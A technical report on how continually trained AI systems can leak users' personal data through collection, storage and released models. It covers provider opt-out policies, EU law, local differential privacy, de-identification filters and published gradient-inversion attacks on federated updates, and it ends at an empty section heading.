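# Privacy leakage in continual learning pipelines, from data collection to the trained model

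## How a continually trained system handles personal data

Continual learning trains one model on data that arrives over time, without retraining it from scratch on everything seen so far. Developers use it for products whose data goes out of date quickly, such as phone keyboards, recommendation feeds, advertising, and coding assistants. Most of the new data in these products comes from their users, and it contains private information as well as the patterns developers want the model to learn. In this setting, a privacy leak occurs when that private information reaches someone who should not have it, whether through data on its way to a server, the copies the server keeps, or the trained model.

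### Learning in instalments

*Continual Learning for Smart City* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of urban applications, gives the usual formal description, which divides the incoming data into tasks. A task can be a week of user messages or a new set of classes for an image recogniser to tell apart. When task τ arrives, the developer already has a model trained on tasks 1 to τ − 1 in turn. In the strict setting, training can use only the data of task τ, yet the resulting model should do well on test data from all τ tasks. Ordinary training fails at this because each step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current data, without protecting the weights that earlier tasks depended on. The resulting loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

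There are three common families of remedies. Replay methods store a small number of past examples in a replay buffer and mix them into later training. For instance, iCaRL, an image-classification method from 2017, saves a few examples of every class. Penalty methods keep no old data and instead penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best-known, elastic weight consolidation, scores each weight by its Fisher information (roughly, how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in that weight) and adds a term to the training loss that grows as high-scoring weights drift from their old values. Architecture methods divide or enlarge the network to give each task its own parameters, and freeze the parameters trained on earlier tasks. Yang and colleagues consider replay more effective than penalties, which protect old abilities but leave limited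 room for new ones. The choice also affects privacy, since replay keeps people's data, and frozen parameters keep whatever values one month's data gave them.

Products go through this cycle at different rates, and the fastest now do it within hours. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, on the suggestions that users accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025), a company post, reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and that rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. In the post's simplified version of the reward, the model receives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so it maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance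 of acceptance is above 25%. The keystroke that dismisses a suggestion is therefore training data, along with the code around it.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding work. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result for regressions and deploys it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a cycle takes about five hours. Neither post covers how long Cursor keeps the interactions or how it protects them. Advertising and recommendation models are updated on similar schedules. *TAGR* (2026) describes the model behind live-stream advertising on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, a system with more than 400 million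 daily users. The model trains continually on streaming interaction logs, and its new parameters are periodically copied to the machines that answer requests. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that is updated daily.

### A keyboard and one of its users

In a hypothetical example, a phone keyboard company retrains its next-word model every week on what users type. One user, Ruth, spends much of March writing to her sister and to a clinic about a new diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. In June she asks the company to delete her data. Real products are similar. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft fine-tuned a language model for the SwiftKey keyboard on about 628 million sentences from 6.8 million users. Some users in such data had about 20 sentences and others 67,000.

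The system first collects a raw record, in this case the sentence as Ruth typed it. A developer can remove some details from the record before using it. Microsoft's team replaced all named entities with a general placeholder, which would remove the name of Ruth's clinic but probably leave her symptoms.

Designs differ in what they send to the server, and the simplest sends the sentence itself. Federated learning lets many devices contribute to one model without handing over their raw data in readable form. In its original version, Ruth's phone computes a model update, the gradient or weight change that her sentences produce, and sends only that. Google trained models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, this way and has since built a replacement. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system. Phones now upload the training text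 in encrypted form, and only programs on a published list can decrypt it, inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program it runs.

Storing training data creates more copies of it. The company may keep Ruth's sentence in a log, or in a replay buffer that can return it to training months later. It may keep only features, the internal numbers that the network computes from the sentence. The new Gboard system limits how long stored data can be used by having the decryption keys expire. In an example from Daly and colleagues with a 30-day limit, a training run that starts when its oldest data is a week old has 23 days to produce results. The system enforces the limit on a best-effort basis.

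Training turns the data into weights, usually several sets of them. Daly and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that trains for 1,000 rounds and outputs an intermediate model every ten; the Japanese keyboard model they trained took 3,000 rounds. The company then releases a snapshot, one version of a model it keeps updating. A keyboard snapshot goes onto customers' phones, where the SwiftKey model takes up about six megabytes.

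### Who can see what

Different people can look in at different points along this route, and they see very different things.

| Observer | Where | What is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Between phone and server | Encrypted traffic; the sentence or the model update only if the encryption fails |
| Server operator | Arrival, storage and training | Everything that arrives or stays in readable form |
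| Intruder or insider | Storage and training machines | Logs, replay buffers, stored features, old and current weights |
| Other participants in federated training | The shared model, round after round | Changes in the model that other people's data caused |
| Customer | The released snapshot | Its answers to queries, or the weights themselves if the model runs on the phone |

Designs differ most in what the server operator can learn. Researchers often assume an honest-but-curious server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In Gboard's old system, Google protected against such a server with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many participants' updates. In the new system, the operator can still see which uploads go into each round of training, but not their contents. Daly and colleagues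 acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

*Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which a malicious participant in training infers information about the others from the shared parameters alone. Customers can also change a continually trained model through their input, as well as query it. The oldest of several such cases in the catalogue of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and that users corrupted in less than 24 hours. The attackers prepared their input after Tay's release, counting on later updates to absorb it.

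Studies often test protection against one observer and assume the rest can be trusted, which limits how widely their results apply. *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy* (2026), for instance, treats the training data and the replay store as safe and tests only whether queries to a language model can extract users' registered email addresses. A good score on that test would not show that the addresses are safe from an employee who copies the replay store.

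### Membership, reconstruction and a mathematical limit

Attacks on personal data in machine learning mostly have one of two aims. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, or a guess at one, and tries to determine whether it was in a model's training data. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it uses, so in a simple version of the attack, the attacker measures the error on the suspect record and infers that it was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold. If Ruth's employer suspected her diagnosis, they could type out a likely sentence and test whether the keyboard had trained on it. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the data, for example by extracting Ruth's name and "multiple sclerosis"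 from a model update or a snapshot without ever having seen her messages.

Differential privacy limits both. It is a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the distribution of what a system releases. Suppose that X and X′ are two datasets, identical except that X contains Ruth's data and X′ does not, and that M is a training procedure with some randomness in it, usually noise added to the gradients. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs of datasets and every set S of possible results,

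Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy. NIST interprets δ as the probability that information leaks by accident. This probability should be tiny, and the SwiftKey team set it at one in 100 million.

Let S be the outcome that the finished keyboard model suggests Ruth's illness when given her name. If we ignore δ, her messages can make S at most e^ε times as likely as it would have been without them. At ε = 1 this factor is about 2.7, so a chance of 1 in 10,000 becomes at most 2.7 in 10,000. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and the same chance could rise to almost 30 per cent. The bound also limits how sure an attacker can become that Ruth's messages were in the data. An attacker who starts at even odds can end up at most 73 per cent sure when ε = 1, but 99.97 per cent sure when ε = 8.

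Deployed systems have used budgets on both sides of 8. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) treats ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong, provided that δ is small, and reports values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 Gboard models. Abouelenin and colleagues set a target of 14 for SwiftKey, which makes the factor e^ε about 1.2 million, a bound that rules out very little. However, this is a worst-case bound, and real attacks may fall far short of it. How far short is hard to determine from theory, so NIST recommends that developers also attack their own models and measure the leakage.

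The guarantee also depends on how much of a person's data X′ leaves out. If the two datasets differ by a single sentence, the guarantee covers each of Ruth's sentences separately, and a diagnosis that she mentions forty times has much weaker protection. For a keyboard, the useful unit is the whole person. Privacy losses also add up over many weekly updates, under rules called composition. The guarantee covers only what the procedure releases. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* states, in a slide on hacked servers, that it does not necessarily protect data at rest.

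### What continual learning adds

Yang and colleagues argue that continual learning needs to collect user data periodically, sometimes without authorisation, and that leakage "may occur everywhere during data collection, transmission, or storage". They add that a continually trained model may have accumulated a vast amount of historical knowledge that someone could illicitly extract, and they call for methods that forget selectively. They raise these risks in a discussion of open problems, without an attack or measurement to support them, so the passage is better read as a list of places to look for leakage than as a finding.

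Much of how a continually trained system handles personal data is common to any service that trains on user data. A company that trains a model once also collects, transmits and stores personal data, and its model can also memorise it. Continual training differs in its repeated collection, data retention and number of model versions.

A continually trained system can collect data from the same person many times. On the older Gboard system, a phone could contribute once every six days. One English model trained for 85 days, and by round 5,000 the same phone could have taken part in up to eight rounds. The newer system cut that to three because it has all the uploads before training starts and can plan the schedule. Eight contributions from one person might cover a diagnosis, the name of a drug and the dates of appointments, which together reveal more than any one of them does. Models also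 go stale, which pushes companies to keep asking for more data, and permission has to keep pace. Because of privacy regulations such as the GDPR, SwiftKey's developers could at first train only on typing data from 2018 or earlier, and their models handled recent language poorly. Differential privacy later helped them move to newer data.

Continually trained systems retain personal data mostly through replay. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, compares replay with penalty methods and with distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one. It identifies replay as the method that introduces a new vulnerability, because the buffer of old data becomes a target. A buffer with a few examples per class still exposes fewer people than full retraining, which needs the entire archive, but the people in the buffer stay exposed for longer than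 strict continual learning would require.

Yang and colleagues' wording makes the accumulation of knowledge in the model sound more certain than it is. A model that forgets old tasks may also forget Ruth's sentences, at least in part. Any method that reduces forgetting works against this loss, because in preserving old abilities it may well preserve traces of the people whose data the model was trained on.

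A continually trained system can release many versions of its model. Composer can be released every five hours, which would produce more than thirty versions in a week. Some versions are live at the same time. In *CARE* (2026), a system that improves customer-service agents from real conversations, a new candidate has to pass offline tests and then an online comparison with the deployed version before replacing it. An observer with access to two consecutive versions can compare them, and the differences come largely from the data added in between. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi et al., 2026) therefore requires a privacy guarantee to cover the full sequence of released models. It shows that the usual proofs fall short because adding or removing a single contribution changes every later update. Ruth's request in June raises the same problem. The company can erase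 her messages from its logs and buffer, but it has released about a dozen snapshots since March, each trained on top of the last, and copies of them may still be on other people's phones.

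## Leakage during data collection

A company that retrains every week needs a steady supply of personal data. It keeps collecting data from users who agreed years ago or never changed a setting, and it also collects data about people who never agreed. Repeated collection adds another risk, because many small reports from one person can together establish a fact that any single report would leave in doubt.

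### Defaults and opt-outs

Most large consumer AI services train on what users type unless they opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes this policy for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding agent. In the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, training depends on a setting called Keep activity. An earlier form of that setting was on by default for adults in March 2025. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority warned LinkedIn members in *LinkedIn begins training its artificial intelligence model* that the company turns on its training setting automatically.

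Anthropic previously trained on consumer chats only if users had switched the option on. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks terms of service. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The table below also draws on Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and, for LinkedIn, on help text quoted by Windows Latest (2025).

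| Provider | If the user does nothing | How to stop it | Effect on earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats | Privacy portal or data controls | The promise covers new conversations only |
| Anthropic | Requires a choice; the terms allow training unless the user switches it off | Privacy settings | Stored chats stay out of future runs, but remain in runs already started and models already trained |
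| Google (Gemini) | Trained on adults' chats by default as of March 2025 | Turn off Keep activity | The promise covers future chats only |
| LinkedIn, via Windows Latest | Trains on members' content, but not private messages | Data privacy settings | Past training stands |

None of these opt-outs affects a model that has already trained on the data. If a company trains each new model from scratch without that data, the problem ends when it retires the old model. In continual training, the influence of old chats carries over from version to version, and removing it requires machine unlearning, which is harder than changing a setting.

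The opt-outs have exceptions too. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats along with a user's feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that conversations flagged for safety review can help train the company's safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 terms also cover the whole of any old chat that a user resumes, so reopening a year-old chat to ask one more question may bring all of it into training.

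Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. This protects users' privacy during the review, but it also means that erasing their activity doesn't delete the reviewed chats, which Google keeps for up to three years.

### Old consent and other people's data

Some training data is older than the product it is used to train. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on the public posts and comments of adults in the EU, and on their conversations with its assistant. The training includes all such past posts, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). A public comment from 2012 could therefore be used for training thirteen years later unless its writer filled in the objection form. Meta notified people in the app and by email, and it excludes private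 messages between friends and family.

Software can also change after people install it. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group EFF, gives the example of Grammarly, a grammar checker that gradually became an AI product and now collects and stores much of what people type into it. Someone who installed it ten years ago may never have noticed the change.

Data about other people is harder to deal with because they have no setting to change. Ruth's messages in March mention her sister, who never agreed to the keyboard's terms. AI agents, which act for a user inside their accounts, make this problem worse because they can read whole mailboxes. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator that supervises many of the large technology companies for the EU, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*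 (2026). Several companies had planned to train on data that agents and similar tools extract from private messages. The Commission told them that such training breaches the GDPR and intrudes on both users and non-users, and the companies committed not to do it. The statement concerns agents, but a keyboard reads the same private messages as the user types them, and they seem no less private there.

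### The legal basis in Europe

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. AI developers mostly rely on legitimate interests rather than consent. This basis lets them start without asking but gives people a right to object, so European users usually get an opt-out or an objection form instead of a request for permission. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, set out three conditions for relying on legitimate interests. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The same test applies to user data as to scraped data.

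In a December 2024 opinion, the board accepted that developers can use this basis for AI if they pass the test. Meta then went ahead with its European plans, and in May 2025 a Cologne court refused a German consumer group's request to stop it. Regulators are more guarded about individual companies. After a review described in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025), LinkedIn reduced the data it would use, shortened the period it would draw on, and added filters for sensitive content such as trade-union pages. The Commission saw no need for further action at that point, but noted that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant. Health data like Ruth's diagnosis has extra protection, and legitimate interests alone cannot justify using it.

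The law may soon become looser. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position that would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from a German AI news site, says the article would codify the common but legally disputed practice of developing and running AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb's *AI* (2026), from Max Schrems's privacy group, argues that the text goes much further and presumes that a company's interests outweigh people's rights, even for people who were never its customers. They disagree over whether companies would still have to weigh those interests and rights in each case. If so, the change is modest. The article is not yet law, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

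### Noise added on the device

A legal basis permits data collection but does not make the data less revealing. Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its data before sending it, which reduces what the data reveals. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the oldest method, randomized response, in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Each respondent privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, to decide whether to answer truthfully, so a "yes" does not prove that their true answer is yes.

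Suppose a phone reports whether its owner has a chronic illness. With a budget of ε = 1, it sends the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73, and the opposite answer with probability 0.27. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e, which is exactly the limit that ε = 1 allows. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*, give the general definition. A noisy reporting method Q satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two possible inputs S and S′ and any message y,

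Pr[Q(S) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Q(S′) = y]

This limit applies to the message itself, so it holds even if the server operator is the attacker.

The server can still estimate the share of users who are ill. If 10 per cent are ill, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27, or about 31.5 per cent. Because the noise rate is known, the server can calculate the original 10 per cent from this figure. With 10,000 users, the noise raises the standard error of the estimate from 0.3 percentage points, if everyone reported honestly, to about 1. The company would need roughly eleven times as many users to offset this.

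### Thirty-one reports of one fact

The noise that protects Ruth on a single day gives her almost no protection over a month if the phone sends a fresh noisy report every day and the fact never changes. Each report is still true with probability 0.73, but the errors are independent and tend to cancel, so an attacker who takes the majority answer over 31 reports is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

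The privacy budget grows with the number of reports. Under the simplest composition rule, 31 reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 31. In the worst case, when all 31 reports agree, they shift the attacker's odds by a factor of e^31, or about 29 trillion. In a typical month, about 23 reports are true and 8 are false. Each "yes" multiplies the attacker's odds that the true answer is "yes" by e, and each "no" divides them by e, so the 15 extra true reports shift the odds toward the truth by a factor of e^15, or about 3.3 million. The formal budget greatly overstates the typical loss, but the typical loss is still enough to reveal the true answer.

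One remedy is memoization, in which the device draws a noisy answer once, stores it and reuses it. Google's RAPPOR, which Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova described in 2014, used memoization to collect statistics from the Chrome browser. For a yes/no fact, with the noise parameter set to one half, the device keeps the truth with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks "yes" or "no" at random. The stored answer is therefore true with probability 3/4, and its lifetime budget is ln 3, about 1.1. Averaging any number of reports can reveal only the stored answer, which may be false. RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to each report, because a long, unchanging string of stored random bits would identify the device.

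Memoization works as long as the fact stays the same. When Ruth is diagnosed in March, the true answer changes from "no" to "yes", so the phone needs a second stored answer. At ε = 1, without extra daily noise, the two stored answers differ 61 per cent of the time, and the phone's reports then change on the day of the diagnosis. Most of these changes (53 of the 61 percentage points) are from "no" to "yes", so the reports reveal the direction as well as the date to the server. Fresh daily noise makes the date harder to identify, but averages over the weeks before and after would still show the change.

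Facts that can take many values are harder to protect, since each new value needs another stored answer and uses more of the privacy budget. Microsoft had this problem when collecting daily app-usage times from Windows. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes a method in which each device rounds its usage to one of a few coarse levels, using a random offset picked once, and stores one noisy bit per level. Small daily changes then usually produce the same stored bit. Before each report, the device also flips the bit with a fixed probability to hide when its usage moves between levels, though lasting changes in behaviour can still show. The method suits counters that stay near a stable value, but not typed text, because people write something new every day.

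### Daily budgets and new words

Apple handled repeated collection more simply, by renewing each device's privacy allowance every day. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues analyzed the macOS Sierra code and found that each item a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day across four uses, including emoji and new words. Over 31 days, the permitted total was 496. This total matters only if someone can link the reports to one device, and it is a limit on the possible privacy loss, not a measure of what Apple learned. Apple still uses the local approach. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple asks devices whose owners share analytics whether they have seen a given fragment of a prompt for its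 emoji generator, and the devices return a noisy answer.

Google's search for words missing from its Gboard keyboard's vocabulary shows how much privacy budget open-ended text requires. People type phone numbers and addresses as well as slang. Sun and colleagues had phones help build the words one character at a time. If the server already knows that "COV" is a common beginning, a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" contributes only "COVI", hidden in a random list of candidates. With Google's settings, each step has about a million candidates, and the phone's list contains 46 of them, including the real one about half the time.

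To limit repetition, Google let each phone take part in only one step and contribute at most 60 words from 60 days. The search used 15 million phones in the United States. The words it found, such as "afternoonish", "dragonborn" and "srry", accounted for 16.8 per cent of the out-of-vocabulary words that a test group typed. The team calculated that a string that appeared fewer than 45 times had at most a 5 per cent chance of being included in the results.

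The local budget was ε = 10 per word, because in tests the search found noticeably fewer words below that level. At ε = 10, a message can be about 22,000 times more likely under one word than under another, which is weak protection against someone who sees an individual phone's message. Most of the 46 candidates would be gibberish, so a reader could probably pick out the real word if it was among them. Sun and colleagues report a stronger figure, ε = 0.315, for the combined results, but it depends on the server never keeping the individual messages, either because secure aggregation hides them or because Google discards them. Both figures cover one word at a time. For a phone's full set of 60 words, the local budget adds up to 600, and Sun and colleagues leave a guarantee for whole users to future work.

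Google has since moved away from relying on noise added on each phone. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) describes a system that finds new words by processing encrypted uploads in trusted hardware. The system adds noise after pooling the words, so it needs far less noise.

### Removing personal details before upload

A company can also collect less data. EU law calls this data minimization, and the EDPB draft recommends that developers set precise collection criteria and filter out whole categories of data before collecting anything. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* describes separating chats from the user's ID, and the company also filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training datasets. These steps come before training but after the company has received the raw conversation, and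 only measures applied on the device protect a user from the server operator.

Filters also miss some identifying details, and how many depends on what counts as a miss. *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (Kocaman et al., 2025) tested four systems on 48 medical documents in which experts had marked every identifying detail. The systems were scored by F1, which combines missed details with false alarms and is 100 per cent for a perfect filter. John Snow Labs' software scored 96 per cent, Microsoft's Azure service 91, Amazon's 83 and GPT-4o 79. The researchers work for John Snow Labs and the sample is small, so the ranking is less reliable than the finding that all four systems made mistakes.

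The chance that a filter leaks a detail grows with repetition, as does the leakage from noisy reports. If a filter misses 1 per cent of clinic names and Ruth mentions her clinic 40 times, the chance that at least one mention gets through is 33 per cent. At a 9 per cent miss rate, it is 98 per cent. These figures assume that misses are independent. In practice, a filter that recognizes the clinic's name will probably catch it nearly every time, and one that does not will let most of the 40 mentions through.

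Text can leak private information even after names are removed. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who knows a few ordinary facts about a person can learn more about them from cleaned text. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions built around patient descriptions, Azure's tool for removing personal details left 74 per cent of the information unprotected.

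## Reconstructing data from a transmitted model update

Federated learning doesn't necessarily solve the problem of leaky filters. Ruth's sentences stay on her phone, but the server may be able to reconstruct them from the model update the phone uploads. The server sent the phone the model and usually has the training settings too, so the main unknown is Ruth's data. Recovering training examples from the update computed on them is called gradient inversion. Researchers have published working attacks since 2019, but they still disagree about how many real systems are vulnerable.

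### Searching for data that fits the update

Suppose the server has a guess at the private data. It can run the guess through its own copy of the model, compute the resulting gradient and compare it with the one that the phone sent. A close match suggests that the guess is close to the original. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues turned this test into an attack in 2019. As Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, write it, the attacker looks for

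(x̂, ŷ) = argmin over (x, y) of d( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x\*, y\*) )

Here x\* and y\* are the real input and its label, such as an image and its class. ∇L is the gradient of the training error with respect to the model's weights, and d measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker has only the gradient from the real input, which arrived in the update. The attacker starts from random noise, computes the gradient it produces, and changes the noise slightly to bring the two gradients closer. After thousands of repetitions, the noise may become a recognisable copy of the private image.

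The 2019 attack worked on small, simple networks. In 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues extended it to larger images and to ResNets, a more modern family of image models. They compared the directions of the two gradients but not their lengths, and they penalised guesses with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, since natural images are mostly smooth. Later attacks have mostly kept this objective and varied what they assume the attacker knows in advance.

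Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Invert*, found that some defences were also weaker than they had seemed. Compressing gradients had seemed to stop attacks with little loss of accuracy, but it failed against a model they had trained on other data to reconstruct inputs from gradients. Their attack worked on both text and images.

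### Recovering an input exactly

There is a shortcut that needs no search when the network's first layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its neurons receives the whole input. A neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive. Otherwise, it outputs zero, and the example contributes nothing to the gradient of that neuron's weights.

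Let c be the neuron's sensitivity, the rate at which the training error changes as the neuron's total rises. By the chain rule, the weight gradient is c × x, where x is the input, and the bias gradient is c. If only one example in the batch activates the neuron, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels c and leaves x. For an input of (3, 5) and a sensitivity of 0.2, the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing gives 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and 1.0 / 0.2 = 5, the exact input. In a medical model, these two numbers might be a patient's days in hospital and number of earlier admissions.

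A batch usually contains many examples, and the server receives the sum of their gradients. If a second patient, (1, 1) with a sensitivity of 0.1, activates the same neuron, the sums are (0.7, 1.1) and 0.3, and dividing them gives about (2.3, 3.7), which matches neither patient. Earlier attacks of this kind could therefore recover only examples that were alone in activating some neuron. Even with full control of the network's weights, Boenisch and colleagues recovered only about half of a batch of 100 in a single round.

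*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets around this limit by subtraction. If some other neuron responds only to (1, 1), the server recovers that patient first. It then subtracts that patient's contribution to the shared neuron, (0.1, 0.1) and 0.1, which leaves (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2. The division now gives (3, 5). Each recovered example can expose others, so the process may recover most of the batch.

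To calculate a contribution, the server also needs the example's label. It tries every possible label and keeps the one that correctly predicts the bias gradient it received. A blend such as (2.3, 3.7) fits no label, so the server can use the same check to identify genuine results.

The tests used a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. A server that only observed the updates recovered 99.7 per cent of the images in batches of 64 from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 94.7 per cent in batches of 128, and 17.5 per cent in batches of 256. In batches of 128 from other datasets, the attack recovered every image from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, but only two thirds of those from the similar CIFAR-10 and under 2 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST. A server that altered the biases before sending out the model recovered more than 90 per cent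 of the examples in many batches of several hundred.

Unusual examples are the most exposed. An image unlike the rest of the batch is more likely to be the only one that activates a particular neuron. The attack recovers such images first, then subtracts their contributions from the update to recover others. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in five passes before stalling. The first images recovered were visibly unusual, and many were darker than the rest. If medical records behave the same way, those of patients with rare conditions would be among the first recovered.

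The passive tests used a network whose first layer had random weights, as it would at the very start of training, although the abstract describes an honestly trained network. A continually trained model in its twentieth week of updates has quite different weights, and the experiments do not show how much an observer would recover from it.

### Why modern image models resist

Valadi and colleagues (last revised 2026) reach a much more reassuring conclusion about gradient matching. They gave an honest-but-curious server generous conditions, with one image per update, a known label and many attempts under different settings. At a standard image size of 224 × 224 pixels, the attack recovered only noise or faint traces of colour from four of five modern ImageNet classifiers. The fifth, Swin-T, leaked a partial image with recognisable structure, but adding a second image to the batch reduced the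 result almost entirely to noise. The attack also failed on three object detectors when they computed updates in the normal training mode.

Small design choices often determined whether images could be reconstructed. One was the mode of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using statistics such as their average. In training mode, these statistics come from the private images, which makes the images harder to recover from the gradient. One version of ResNet-18 was resistant in this mode but vulnerable when the client used fixed statistics, as models do after training. Another version, which applies the same operations in a different order, was vulnerable even in training mode.

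An attack can fail because the information is missing or because the search is poor. To tell these apart, the team moved in small steps from random noise to the real image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. With the detectors in training mode, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the step towards the real image did in 88 to 97 per cent of cases, so a search starting from noise had almost nothing to guide it. For two classifiers adapted for small images, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the step towards the real image was nearly always the best, yet the attack still failed, probably because many other images produce almost the same gradient.

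The study tested each setting on only one image. Its conclusions don't cover attackers who have a generative model trained on similar images, or common medical-imaging setups, whose small networks and low-resolution images resemble the vulnerable cases. Most of the team work at Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software, so they have an interest in the outcome. But they published their code and used a stronger attack than earlier studies of ResNets.

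The two papers do not contradict each other, because they test different attacks on different networks.

| | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Valadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Division and subtraction | Search by gradient matching |
| Network | One hidden layer, fully connected to the input | Convolutional and transformer image models |
| Update | One gradient, from 64 to 1,024 examples | One gradient, usually from a single image |
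| Result for an observing server | Nearly all ImageNet images in batches of up to 128 | Partial image from one of five modern classifiers |
| Closest deployment | Small models for records or sensor readings | Current image classifiers and detectors |

Neither paper covers text. A keyboard model usually starts with an embedding table, which holds one row of weights for each word or word fragment. Unless the model also uses this table to score its predictions, only the rows for words in the training text get a nonzero gradient. An update from Ruth's phone could therefore show the server that she had typed "sclerosis" without any reconstruction, though it would not directly show the sentence around the word.

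### Updates after many local steps

Both papers also assume that a client sends the gradient from a single step, which few large systems do. To save bandwidth, most use federated averaging, in which each device trains for several steps on its own data and sends only the total change in the weights. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović et al., 2022) explains why this is harder to attack. After the first step, the device computes gradients on weights that it never sends to the server. It also uses a different batch at each step, in an order unknown to the server, and the changing weights make the labels harder to infer.

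One attack simulates a client's whole training run on guessed images, then adjusts the images until the simulated weights match the ones the client sent. When the client had trained for ten passes over 50 images of handwritten characters, the attack recovered more than 45 per cent of them, while an earlier method recovered under 10 per cent.

*NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the computationally intensive simulation. The server knows the weights at the start and end of the device's training, so the attack computes gradients at two points near the line between them and averages these gradients to approximate the whole run. After 100 local steps on 50 images from CIFAR-100, the reconstructed pixels were off by about 5 per cent of the brightness range, compared with 8 per cent for the best earlier attack. After 250 steps, the errors were about 6 and 12 per cent.

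The attack worked best at 25 local training steps, so more local training did not steadily make it harder. The main tests show that local training alone is not a reliable protection. They used small networks with random weights and gave the attacker the correct labels, so they do not show that a large, well-trained model leaks as much.

### The Swedish hospital pilot

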